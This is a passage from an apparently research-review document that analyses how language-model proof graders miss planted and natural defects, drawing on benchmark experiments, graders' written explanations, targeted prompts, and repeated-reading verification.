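|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 20 | 38% (23–55%) | 29 | 9% (3–24%) |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 18 | 10% (3–30%) | 20 | 0% (0–16%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 5% (1–24%) | 19 | 5% (1–24%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 0% (0–30%) | 9 | 0% (0–30%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 7% (1–31%) | 13 | 7% (1–31%) |
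| **Total** | **95** | **79** | **17% (11–26%)** | **90** | **5% (2–12%)** |

The brackets give 95% intervals, which are the true miss rates that fit the counts reasonably well.

The whole-proof grader did worst on hidden premises. It caught 20 of 32, so its true catch rate for them could be anywhere from about 45% to 77%. It caught 59 of the other 63 planted defects, and chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

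The counts are too small to rank the other four defects. For example, the whole-proof grader caught all nine circular arguments, but a grader that misses a quarter of such arguments would still catch all nine about 8% of the time.

The step-by-step grader's advantage was mostly in catching hidden premises. It caught 12 defects that the whole-proof grader missed, and missed one that the whole-proof grader caught. Judging from the table, nine or ten of the 12 were hidden premises, and two were fabricated citations. If the graders were equally good, each of these 13 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of at least 12 favoring the step-by-step grader would be 14/8192, or 0.0017 (0.0034 counting equally lopsided results in either direction).

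The researchers had already seen this pattern in a smaller set of 24 handmade proofs, which they graded with Claude Opus. The step-by-step grader caught all 24 defects. The whole-proof grader missed two, both among the seven hidden premises. Because they then built the larger set to test whether the pattern would hold, its appearance there is less likely to be a coincidence.

These rates may not apply to mathematical proofs. The 95 arguments cover 15 subjects, including physics, biology and economics, with about six arguments in each. An economist may leave out an assumption that all economists make, and it isn't clear that a grader should object. The paper also doesn't describe any expert check that each argument contained the planted defect and no others.

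The step-by-step grader may also have caught more defects partly because it was stricter. The researchers included 15 sound arguments but don't report how many each grader rejected. The full system was strict in a separate test on expert-level questions, where it did not certify 58 of 155 correct answers.

The experiment also leaves out several defects. None of its five categories is for unproved steps, omitted cases, generalising from examples or changed problems.

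### Errors the format hides and errors the grader overlooks

*Theoria* proposes an explanation for the gap on hidden premises. A grader can miss an error because the format of the argument doesn't show it, or because the grader overlooks an error that the format does show. The overall miss rate is therefore

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(overlooked, given exposed).

The step-by-step format is meant to reduce the first term. It represents an argument as a series of states, each listing what has been established and what remains to be found. Each move to a new state must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem, and that justification must account for every change between the two states.

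The flawed solution of x² = 5x goes from a state containing the equation to one containing x = 5, and justifies the change by dividing by x. That step is valid only if x is not 0, and no earlier state includes that condition. The writer would have to add "x is not 0" as a separate line and justify it, but no justification is possible because x = 0 also satisfies the equation. In ordinary prose, the writer can divide by x without mentioning the condition.

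The step-by-step format should help less with other defects. A wrong number is visible in either format. So is the name of a misapplied theorem, and the grader still has to judge whether the theorem's conditions hold. The researchers therefore predicted that the step-by-step format would help with hidden premises and fabricated citations, but not with arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. The results fit all four predictions. The researchers made no prediction about circular reasoning, and both graders caught every example of it.

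The formula also shows how large the effect of the format would have to be. Suppose the step-by-step format exposes every hidden premise, so that its three misses in 32 are all oversights, a rate of about 9%. Suppose also that the whole-proof grader overlooks exposed premises at the same rate. If u is the share of premises that prose leaves unexposed, then

0.375 = u + (1 − u) × 0.094,

which gives u = 0.31. Prose would have to hide nearly a third of the planted premises. Nobody has measured this share directly, and it is hard to say what would count as "exposed" in ordinary prose.

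The format narrows the search for a hidden premise to a single step, but it doesn't always make the premise visible, which weakens the explanation. According to *Theoria*, a hidden premise must either appear in the new state without a justification or be absent from it, and a correct grader would reject the step in both cases. But to notice that a premise is absent, the grader has to work out what the step needs, which is also what makes hidden premises hard to find in prose.

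The improvement could also come partly from the extra effort spent on each step. The step-by-step grader examines each step in a separate call to the model, with instructions suited to the type of justification, while the whole-proof grader examines the entire argument in one call. Extra effort could barely improve the detection of arithmetic errors, because the whole-proof grader had already caught 19 of the 20.

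Even perfect checking of every step would miss some errors. The researchers give the example of misreading "at most" as "at least" in the opening state. Each later step could be valid, but the argument would solve a different problem. Their system separately checks the opening state against the problem, though they acknowledge that it can still miss subtle misreadings. They also mention a term whose meaning shifts gradually over several steps, with no single step at fault.

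### Proofs with every premise on the page

A formal language goes further than *Theoria*'s format, because a program can enforce its rules. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a small language for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A step in this language can use only a premise, a current assumption or something the proof has already derived, so a hidden premise appears as a step that uses a formula the proof hasn't established. In one proof GPT-5 wrote for a related task, a branch that assumed "not C" claimed A without deriving it, and the checking program reported an error at that line.

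The grading task has 300 proofs, half of them correct, with a median length of 29 lines. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers planted random errors in some of these. Language models wrote the rest, and any errors in those proofs are ones the models made themselves. A program determined whether each proof was correct and where its first error was, so the labels don't depend on expert opinion about how much a proof may leave out. The models being tested had to judge whether each proof was correct and, if they rejected it, identify its first error.

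| Grader | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

The best graders were nearly always right, while GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than chance. The gap between the two columns for o3 shows that it gave the right verdict but the wrong diagnosis on about one proof in ten, even though the errors are not in dispute.

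These results are consistent with the idea that graders overlook fewer errors when a proof states every premise. They are only weak evidence about mathematical proofs written in prose, because propositional logic requires no knowledge of theorems and the proofs are short. The percentages also combine false acceptances with false rejections. The task classifies errors as concerning syntax, the form of a rule's inputs, or logic, so it gives no separate miss rate for hidden premises.

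Experiments in other fields have also found that model judges have trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in written reasoning about moral situations. Six models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. People detected only 39% of omissions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations. Like a gap in a proof, a fact missing from a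 medical note leaves the judge no faulty sentence to point to, although the two kinds of omission are not the same.

### Altered olympiad solutions

Trojan-Bench, a collection of 48 solutions by Ospanov and colleagues, contains olympiad proofs with planted defects. The researchers started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and matched each part to the points it earned under the marking scheme. They then chose a target score at random and introduced errors that should lower the score to that target. Two experts marked every solution independently, discussed their disagreements and settled on a final score.

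The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The two experts' independent scores had a kappa of 0.76.

Graders did worse, even with both a reference solution and the marking scheme. Their kappas were all below 0.70, which educational researchers sometimes treat as the minimum for automated scoring. With neither aid, the highest kappa was 0.53. When GPT-5 graded each solution 16 times and the researchers took its most common score, its kappa was 0.62 with both aids and 0.47 with neither.

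A low kappa can come from harsh grading as well as from missed defects. With the aids, GPT-5 scored proofs about one point too high on average, which could mean that it missed some errors or underestimated how serious they were. Without them, it scored proofs about half a point too low, so some of its disagreement with the experts in that setting must come from being too harsh.

An appendix counts the planted errors by type:

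| Type | Count |
|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 |
| Conceptual error | 12 |
| Computational slip | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Trojan-Bench measures how accurately models score flawed proofs, but it doesn't report how often they miss each type of error, and this is hard to work out from the scores. The 48 solutions contain 71 errors, so some have more than one. If experts give such a solution 2 points and a model gives it 4, the scores don't show which error the model missed. To find out, someone would have to compare the model's written comments with each planted error.

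There is some evidence that the way a defect is planted affects grading. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 alter correct solutions to match a target score, then criticise and revise its own changes. The graders' agreement with the correct scores (kappa) was 0.07 higher on average for 48 of these solutions than for 48 solutions to the same olympiad problems that people had altered. The model's defects seem to have been somewhat easier to score, although the correct scores for that set were the model's own targets rather than experts' marks.

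### Why natural proofs seem to show the opposite

Hidden premises were the defect that *Theoria*'s whole-proof grader missed most often. Yet in AdvancedMathBench, assumption errors account for only one of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, and that one was a misapplied theorem. Both graders used GPT-5.5, though perhaps with different reasoning settings, so the choice of model can't explain much of the difference. Both results could be right if the studies define hidden premises differently, if AdvancedMathBench contains very few of them, or if planted defects differ from natural ones.

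The definitions differ. *Theoria* counts as a hidden premise any claim that a step needs but that neither the previous state nor the stated justification supplies. This includes conditions such as "x is not 0", but also most unproved steps, because the missing argument would have supplied a claim that the next step needs. Kong and colleagues put unproved steps under "unjustified leap" or "incomplete argument". Their example of an incomplete argument, a proof that never checks that a function is continuous, would have a hidden premise under *Theoria*'s definition.

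Those two classes made up 58% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's misses. Some of the proofs in them probably wouldn't count as having a hidden premise, but there might be enough that do to remove the conflict. The miss rates are also compatible, since GPT-5.5's miss rate for unjustified leaps is between 19% and 51% based on AdvancedMathBench's figures, and the interval for *Theoria*'s hidden premises is 23% to 55%.

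This explanation depends on which premises the researchers planted, and these may cover a narrower range than their definition allows. The paper's examples are mostly unstated conditions, such as the requirement that a divisor not be zero. If all 32 planted premises were like that, they would be closer to what Kong and colleagues call an unjustified assumption, and some of the conflict would remain.

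A shortage of such proofs in AdvancedMathBench could explain the rest, since the 1% is a share of misses. There were at least four, because the weaker grader, Intern-S2, accepted four. Suppose GPT-5.5 misses 37.5% of them, as it did in *Theoria*. It would catch all of a group of n proofs with probability 0.625<sup>n</sup>:

| Proofs with an unjustified assumption | Chance of catching them all |
|---|---|
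| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 1% |

Zero misses is therefore unsurprising if there were only about four to six such proofs, but hard to explain if there were many more. If the miss rate were 23%, the bottom of *Theoria*'s interval, zero misses would still be plausible with as many as eleven.

That would be a very small part of the roughly 420 flawed proofs, and the evidence on whether such a small share is realistic is mixed. Assumption errors made up 13% of GPT-5.5's own failures as a prover, and the same share of 420 proofs would be about 55. But if Intern-S2 consistently accepted hidden premises, Kong and colleagues' selection method would have removed the hardest examples.

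Planted defects also differ from natural ones in number, which could affect the miss rate. Each argument in *Theoria* was meant to have one defect, while a natural proof often has several. If a grader misses a hidden premise 37.5% of the time and an unrelated second defect 25% of the time, it will miss both only about 9% of the time. It would then accept few natural proofs with hidden premises, even though it is no better at finding those premises.

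Results from Ospanov and colleagues suggest that graders can do much worse on planted defects than on natural ones. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the open model Qwen3.5-27B had a kappa of 0.80 on the model-written proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, but only 0.36 on the planted defects in Trojan-Bench. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.70 to 0.02. An altered solution closely follows a correct one, whereas many natural failures go wrong near the start and are easy to mark. Kappa also tends to be higher when the true scores are more spread out, so not all of the drop reflects harder defects.

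*Theoria* found no clear advantage for step-by-step grading on natural answers. A model answered 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. The step-by-step system accepted 105 of the answers, and 96 of these matched the answer key. Two whole-answer graders were also tested, each limited to the 105 answers it was most confident were correct, and 97 and 98 of these matched. The test checked only final answers, so a correct answer that relied on a hidden premise counted as a success. Even so, the result suggests that an advantage on planted defects may not carry over to ordinary use.

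Planted defects are not always harder to spot. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often partly because they are easy to spot. Some planted omissions may not be real defects. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have accepted some of theirs because the missing step seemed too obvious to mention. *Theoria*'s full system allows for this by letting a step pass if it relies on a standard convention with a published source. If experts would have excused some of the 12 premises that the whole-proof grader missed, its true miss rate is lower than 37.5%.

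The difference in definitions is probably the main explanation, because changing the definition alone could raise the share of hidden premises among GPT-5.5's misses from zero to more than half. AdvancedMathBench's 1% is therefore poor evidence that graders reliably catch hidden premises. *Theoria*'s 37.5% is a direct measurement, but it comes from machine-made arguments, most of which aren't mathematical proofs.

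## What graders' written reasons show about why they miss defects

A wrong verdict shows that a grader missed a defect, but not why. Most graders also explain their verdicts, and some explanations follow the flawed argument closely enough to suggest the reason. Sometimes the grader repeats a flawed step and endorses it, or supplies an argument that the proof leaves out. In other cases it gives marks despite a defect, or marks each part of a proof separately even though the part that the others depend on has failed.

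In these cases, a grader either fails to detect a defect, meaning its explanation never identifies it, or fails to penalise the defect, meaning it identifies the problem but deducts too little. Only graders that give scores show the second failure clearly. If a grader that returns only "accept" or "reject" mentions a gap and accepts the proof, it has treated the gap as non-fatal, but the verdict doesn't show how severely it rated the gap.

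### Repeating the flawed step

Naik and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge olympiad proofs with a short prompt that asked for an analysis and a verdict. One flawed proof combined inequalities in an invalid way. The grader repeated the flawed reasoning in its explanation, marked it as valid and accepted the proof.

A simple error of this type is subtracting one inequality from another. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but subtracting gives 2 > 3, which is false. A grader that writes "subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the bound" has restated the step without testing it. The explanation can still look like a check, because a real check would also begin by restating the step.

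*QEDBENCH* has a similar case in abstract algebra, where the problem asked for a proof of a false statement. One solution claimed to prove it by asserting that the polynomials in two variables x and y form a principal ideal domain. If they did, all polynomials with no constant term would be multiples of a single polynomial g, itself with no constant term. But g would have to divide both x and y, and only constants do. An expert gave this solution 0 and named the false claim as its major mistake. GPT-5.2 Pro gave a proof of the same false statement 0.9 out of 1, writing that it "correctly proves both directions" and that the argument was "mathematically sound".

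In this pattern, the grader fails to detect the defect. The missed defects include ones that a reader can point to in a line, such as misapplied and invented theorems, and invalid inferences like the inequality error, which don't fit any of the seven recurring defects. For example, GPT-5 wrote that "the bijection and counting are clear" about a proof in which the bijection was false, and Seed-OSS-36B approved a step that generalised from one value of x to all of them.

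### Supplying what the proof leaves out

In the second case that Naik and colleagues describe, the proof split the problem into cases but did not handle all of them properly. GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and accepted the proof without mentioning the gap.

It is easy to see how this could happen. Take a proof that n² + n is always even:

> If n is even, then n² and n are both even, so their sum is even.

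A helpful reader will immediately think of the missing case, in which n² and n are both odd and their sum is again even. The theorem is true and the repair takes one line, but the written proof covers only even n, and the reader has to remember that the odd case was not in it.

GPT-OSS-120B could recognise the gap in the olympiad proof. It identified the incomplete case analysis when it was instead prompted to look for repairs the proof needed and to reject the proof if it found any.

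Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, describe a simpler case in which one can see exactly what the grader would have had to add. Their puzzles list numbered facts and rules about everyday situations, and a solver must cite the ones it uses at each step. In one puzzle, the relevant step needs three premises, abbreviated here:

- Operational (established in step 1)
- Dispensers (fact 2)
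- If Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled (rule 5)

The open model QwQ-32B concluded "Controlled" while citing only the first two premises. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, rejected the step because the conclusion does not follow from those premises, neither of which mentions "Controlled". The language-model graders accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this "gap-filling bias".

That interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the graders' verdicts, not on explanations in which they supplied the rule. They may not have checked which rules the step cited. The defect is also mild because Rule 5 was one of the puzzle's premises. The conclusion follows from what the solver was told, and many mathematicians would treat the omission as a missing reference. The olympiad case is more serious because the grader had to invent a central part of the argument.

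Model graders can also reject valid steps. In another solution to the same puzzle, one step used three premises (A or B is true, A rules out infection, and B rules out infection) to correctly conclude that there was no infection. Prover9 confirmed the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used directly as a grader, rejected it. Across a larger sample, the best model grader agreed with human annotators on 87.2% of steps, while a system that used a language model to translate each step for Prover9 agreed on 98.8%. These figures count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, so they don't show how often graders fill gaps.

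Gap-filling leads graders to accept unproved steps, omitted cases and hidden premises. This would help explain why unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments made up most of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in AdvancedMathBench. The frontier models that Naik and colleagues tested had an average miss rate 13.3 percentage points lower than the smaller models. Stronger models can fill larger gaps, which might make them more prone to this error, but if so, their other advantages outweigh it.

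### Giving marks despite a defect

*QEDBENCH* scores proofs from 0 to 1 and treats 0.9 as a pass. Its problem about plane graphs (networks drawn without crossing lines) and their duals shows why we can't tell from the score alone whether a grader missed a defect or noticed it but didn't penalise it.

The dual has a point in each region of the drawing, including the outside, and a line across each original line. A triangle has three points and two regions, so its dual has two points joined by three lines. Those lines divide the plane into three regions, one for each corner of the triangle.

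This correspondence between the old points and the new regions can fail if the graph is in separate pieces. For example, two points with no line between them leave the plane as one region, so the dual is a single point. The dual also has only one region, although the original graph had two points.

The expert gave the five models' proofs only half marks because none of them used the assumption that the graph is connected. A grader that scored such a proof highly may have missed the hidden premise, or detected it but treated it as unimportant. One would have to read the grader's explanation to tell which.

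On a problem about Venn diagrams, graders' explanations show which grader missed a defect and which noticed it but still gave credit. The problem asked for a diagram made of n identical convex polygons that looks the same after rotation. According to *QEDBENCH*, a theorem from 1975 rules this out when n is 6 or more. One solution claimed to construct the diagrams anyway by slightly adjusting the shapes. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that the object was "mathematically impossible" but still gave half marks (0.5). Llama 4 Maverick missed the defect, praising the "rigorous construction" and giving 0.9.

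Gemini's explanation was also partly wrong, because it reached the right conclusion about the solution from a misstated theorem. It said that such diagrams don't exist for any n from 3 upwards, but one does exist for n = 3, since the circles in the familiar diagram of three overlapping circles can be replaced by polygons with enough sides.

The score of 0.5 may not have been too generous, either. A human expert gave one solution to this problem 0.75 while commenting that "The solution is wrong" and that the construction appeared to be impossible. An expert gave another solution 0.5, saying that it should not count as a proof but deserved points because the problem was so hard. So a grader that reports a fatal defect but still gives substantial credit isn't always making a mistake by the standards of the experts it is meant to imitate.

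Ospanov and colleagues planted an error in a solution to the problem about sums of powers of binomial coefficients, shifting an index by one so that the solution could no longer apply its induction hypothesis. Experts gave the solution 5 out of 7, but Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 on all 16 attempts. In at least one attempt, it noticed the wrong index but misjudged its effect on the proof, calling it "a minor typographical error".

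A grader can also give marks to a proof that it recognises as answering a different problem. Asked for a proof about the cheapest way to connect a network, one model submitted a proof that an unrelated problem is computationally hard. The experts gave it 0. GPT-5.2 Pro stated that it was "not applicable to the assigned question" but gave it 0.25, still a failing score, for being coherent.

Defects that graders miss have not been counted separately from defects that they notice but excuse. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that *QEDBENCH*'s experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%, but these rates include both. When the researchers asked for a strict pass or fail instead of a score, the graders' leniency followed the same pattern. If generous partial credit were the main cause, this change should have reduced the leniency. More of the problem therefore seems to come from defects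 that graders don't notice or don't consider serious than from partial credit.

### Marking each item separately

In the last problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, m cupcakes are arranged in a circle, and each of n people gives every cupcake a score. Each person can divide the circle into n runs of neighbouring cupcakes so that their scores for each run add up to at least 1. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that each person's scores for the cupcakes they receive add up to at least 1.

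A standard proof takes one person's division into runs and draws a graph joining each person to every run worth at least 1 to them. By Hall's theorem, everyone can have a different run exactly when every group of people, taken together, is joined to at least as many runs as there are people in the group. If this condition fails, the proof assigns runs to some of the people and shows that the rest still have a smaller version of the same problem. The marking scheme has separate items for defining the graph, using Hall's theorem and reducing the problem.

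One solution in Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues' collection of altered solutions, uses a graph that joins people to individual cupcakes instead of runs of neighbouring cupcakes. This fails, for example, when there are two people and four cupcakes, and both people score every cupcake at ½. Any two neighbouring cupcakes are worth 1, so the cupcakes are easy to share out. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to anybody, so the graph has no edges and Hall's theorem can't be used to match people with cupcakes.

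The experts gave this solution 0. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the marking scheme and a correct solution, gave it 5.25 on average over 16 attempts, most often a 6. It correctly deducted marks for the definition of the graph, then gave full marks for both later items. It justified this by writing that "despite the initial setup error" the solution treated the pieces it removed as intervals. When the total was 6, it had deducted only one point for the error on which everything else depended.

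The grader found the defect and described it as an error, so this is a failure to penalise. The scheme adds up the items as if they were independent, with no rule that an item earns nothing if it depends on an earlier item that failed. A score of 6 is a false acceptance under Grayzel's cut-off, but the proof would fail under the one used in the main analysis by Naik and colleagues.

The experts gave a 0 partly because Ospanov and colleagues chose to penalize errors in fundamental parts of a proof heavily, including errors in the structure of the cupcake runs. A more generous examiner might give a point or two for knowing that Hall's theorem was relevant, but a 6 is hard to justify for a solution with an unusable graph.

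Two smaller models graded solutions to this problem that experts had given 0. GPT-5 Mini wrote that the use of Hall's theorem "relies on the erroneous graph formulation", but still awarded partial credit for it and gave an average score of 5.62. Kimi-K2.5 missed the defect, calling the graph "a viable reformulation" and giving 7 every time. When they graded without the marking scheme or the correct solution, both models identified the graph as a basic error and gave average scores below 1.

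Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a marking scheme leads small models to look for the expected ingredients, such as a mention of Hall's theorem, without checking how they fit together. They say larger models avoid this by carrying an early error through to the later items. But Gemini 3 Pro doesn't avoid it in their own example, so size doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

The defect in the cupcake solution is closest to a misapplied theorem, because Hall's theorem is correct but applying it to this graph can't prove what the solution needs. Graders that mark this way could also miss any other defect in an early step that later steps rely on, including a hidden premise or an omitted case in a lemma.

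### Whether the reasons explain the verdicts

These cases show that the patterns occur, but not how often. Six of the comparisons that Ospanov and colleagues print, including those with GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, are the ones where having a marking scheme changed each model's score the most. Naik and colleagues call both of their patterns "prevalent" across models but don't give a count. The human experts in their data supplied only scores. In their wider search for better prompts, GPT-5 Mini described the errors in 140 flawed proofs, and the researchers checked 15 of those descriptions.

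Even a published example can be misleading. *QEDBENCH* criticises DeepSeek-V3 for deducting marks from a solution that refused to prove a false statement about networks. The solution had argued that one of the statement's two conditions was enough alone, which DeepSeek-V3 called "mathematically accurate". But an expert who marked another solution to the same problem called the same claim "a wrong fact". If the expert is right, the solution deserved to lose marks, but for an error that DeepSeek-V3 missed.

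A model may also write an explanation to suit a score it would have given anyway. When GPT-5 Mini graded one solution without a marking scheme or a correct solution for comparison, it wrote that a chain of inequalities was "asserted without clear derivation". When given both, it called the same chain "clear and valid" and gave the solution 7 on every attempt. The experts gave it 1. At least one of the model's explanations therefore doesn't reflect a careful check of the inequalities.

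Another experiment by Ospanov and colleagues shows how easily a model can justify whatever score it is asked to defend. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to defend each possible score from 0 to 7, then had it rate the defences. For the solution with the wrong index, Gemini called the error "clearly a transcription slip" when defending a 7 and "a critical algebraic error" when defending a 5. It gave both defences the highest rating. Since Gemini could argue equally well for a 5, its usual explanation for a 7 is weak evidence about why it gave that score.

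For the cupcake solution, however, Gemini rated the defence of 0 far above the defences of high scores. The defence of 0 included the objection that applying Hall's theorem to the broken graph was "meaningless". So Gemini could identify the right reason when given it, even though it had not applied it when marking normally. This supports the view that its original mistake was failing to penalise the defect.

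Grading a proof repeatedly may not correct a mistake, because a model can give the same bad reason many times. Gemini graded each of 48 solutions 16 times, and its score never varied on 38 of them. Taking its most common score was no more accurate than using a single attempt.

A better test would be to change the proof and see whether the score and explanation change with it. Collections of planted defects suit this test because they start from correct solutions. For example, one could correct only the definition of the cupcake graph and regrade the solution. If the score barely rose, the definition had little influence on it, whatever the grader wrote. If a grader called an inequality "clear and valid" both with and without its derivation, that phrase would not be evidence that the grader had checked the derivation.

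## What happens when graders are told what to look for

A grader may miss a defect because it can't recognise it, or because it never examines the part of the argument that contains it. Researchers can tell these apart by giving the same model the same proofs with different instructions. If the grader then finds the defect, it was already able to recognise it.

A higher rejection rate doesn't show that a grader is better at finding flaws, because a grader that rejects nearly every proof will reject most flawed ones without finding what is wrong with them. Naik and colleagues tried a strict step-by-step prompt that brought most models' miss rates close to zero, but it also made them reject so many valid proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. A useful test has to check the grader's reasons, or at least count the valid proofs it rejects.

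### Twelve prompts and 140 errors

Naik and colleagues then looked for prompts that lead a grader to the actual error in a proof. They took 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and revised prompts for the grader, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for a set that included, for each proof, at least one prompt that would lead the grader to the described error. In a separate call, GPT-OSS-120B judged whether its own criticism matched the description.

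The search produced twelve prompts, which together led the grader to all but 3 of the 140 errors. (Another passage in the paper puts the number missed at 5.) The strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", tells the grader to assume that the proof is wrong and to fail it over any doubt. It found only 108 of the errors by itself. Most of the rest turned up under other prompts, several of which are much narrower:

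| Prompt | What the grader has to do | Defects it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified Claim Hunter | Ask of each line whether the proof justifies it | Unproved steps, misapplied theorems |
| False Lemma Verifier | Try to refute each stated lemma with a small counterexample | Invented theorems |
| Logic Chain Verifier | List each step's premises and check that the conclusion follows | Circular reasoning, invalid inferences |
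| Non-Sequitur Detector | Check every "therefore" against a list of common mistakes | Hidden premises, unproved steps |

One mistake on the Non-Sequitur Detector's list is cancelling a factor when working with remainders. This is valid only if the factor and the divisor have no common factor greater than 1, a condition that a proof can easily leave unstated. For example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 leave the same remainder on division by 6, but 1 and 4 do not.

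The result suggests that GPT-OSS-120B could detect most of these errors but that its usual prompt didn't make it check for them. However, 137 out of 140 probably overstates its ability. GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them. Even if all 15 were right, up to about 18% of the descriptions could be wrong. GPT-5 Mini could also describe only the errors it detected, so a defect that both models miss would not be counted.

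The researchers also counted successes on the same proofs they had used to develop the prompts. They asked for general instructions, but the False Lemma Verifier includes a warning about removing an edge from a star-shaped network, which seems to come from one particular problem. When two other models used the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B found errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in only 90. About 85% of the errors they found matched the descriptions.

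Twelve prompts also give the grader twelve chances to find an error, so it may have found some of the extra errors by luck. A related experiment helps to separate luck from better instructions. Naik and colleagues ran a second search for a practical grader, which makes twelve calls using eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. This worked better than using the best single prompt twelve times, even with the most favourable voting threshold. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as the ordinary prompt. The grader apparently doesn't check every item on a long list carefully, which would explain why separate calls help.

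The practical grader was also much less strict than the error-finding prompts. With it, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench and rejected 14% of the valid ones. A single error-finding prompt rejected up to 37.3% of the valid proofs. The 137 successes include every error found by at least one of the twelve prompts. A grader that rejected a proof whenever any prompt reported an error would reject at least as many valid proofs as the strictest prompt does alone.

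### Asking the grader to repair the proof

The "Proof Repair" prompt uses graders' tendency to supply missing arguments. The grader must go through the proof and consider, "If this step were wrong, what would need to change to fix it?" If it can name specific changes that the proof needs, it must fail the proof.

The earlier proof that n² + n is always even covers only even n. A grader that fills in the odd case itself could accept the proof. The repair prompt requires the grader to report that case as an addition, which gives it a reason to reject the proof.

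The prompt lists several signs that a proof needs repair. Three correspond closely to omitted cases, hidden premises and unproved steps: a missing case, a claim that needs further conditions and an intermediate result that needs a different proof. The list also includes inequalities that point the wrong way and bounds that are too weak or too strong. It omits circular reasoning and generalising from examples, although a grader could treat either as needing repair.

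This prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to recognise the incomplete case analysis that it had earlier filled in without comment. Naik and colleagues don't report how many omitted cases or unproved steps graders catch overall when given this prompt.

The prompt doesn't specify how large a repair must be for a proof to fail. The paper describes the prompt as failing proofs that need non-trivial fixes, but the prompt itself passes a proof only if it "needs no repairs". Almost any prose proof would benefit from another line somewhere, and a grader that counts every such line as a repair will fail valid proofs.

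### Eight readings of the same proof

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* proposes a simpler approach. The grader reads each proof several times and rejects it if any reading finds an error. This makes sense if a grader notices a defect only some of the time, because more readings give it more chances to catch it.

Kong and colleagues used the rule in the automatic grader for AdvancedMathBench. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert annotations, rewarding it for giving the right reasons as well as the right verdict, and had it read each proof eight times. They tested it on 94 proofs held out from training.

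One reading accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23% of flawed ones. If the eight readings were independent and each had the same error rates on every proof, all eight would accept about 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸) and fewer than one in 100,000 flawed proofs (0.23⁸).

| | One reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
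| Flawed proofs rejected | 77.0% | Over 99.99% | 85.0% |

The observed results are far from what independent readings would produce, so the readings of a given proof must agree strongly. The grader accepted 15% of the flawed proofs in all eight readings. It accepts 23% in a single reading, so about two thirds of the false acceptances in a single reading are proofs it accepts every time. False rejections are just as persistent. The grader rejects 18.6% of valid proofs in a single reading and 20.6% in at least one of the eight, so a valid proof that fails once fails about nine readings in ten on average.

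These estimates are rough because they come from only 94 proofs. The eight-point improvement on flawed proofs is at most seven or eight proofs. But the agreement is striking, since Kong and colleagues had chosen proofs on which the untrained Intern-S2's verdicts varied.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that assuming checks are independent can greatly overstate their reliability. In one example, half of the outputs are correct and each check catches 70% of the errors. If five checks were independent, 99.8% of the outputs that passed them all would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure falls to 95.3%, which makes the share of wrong outputs among those accepted about twenty times higher. Applying the paper's model to the AdvancedMathBench figures for flawed proofs gives a correlation of about 0.8.

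Eight readings still improve the grader, but the benefit depends on how many of the proofs are valid. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are valid, the share of accepted proofs that are flawed falls from 22% to 16%. If only 50 are valid, it falls from 84% to 78%.

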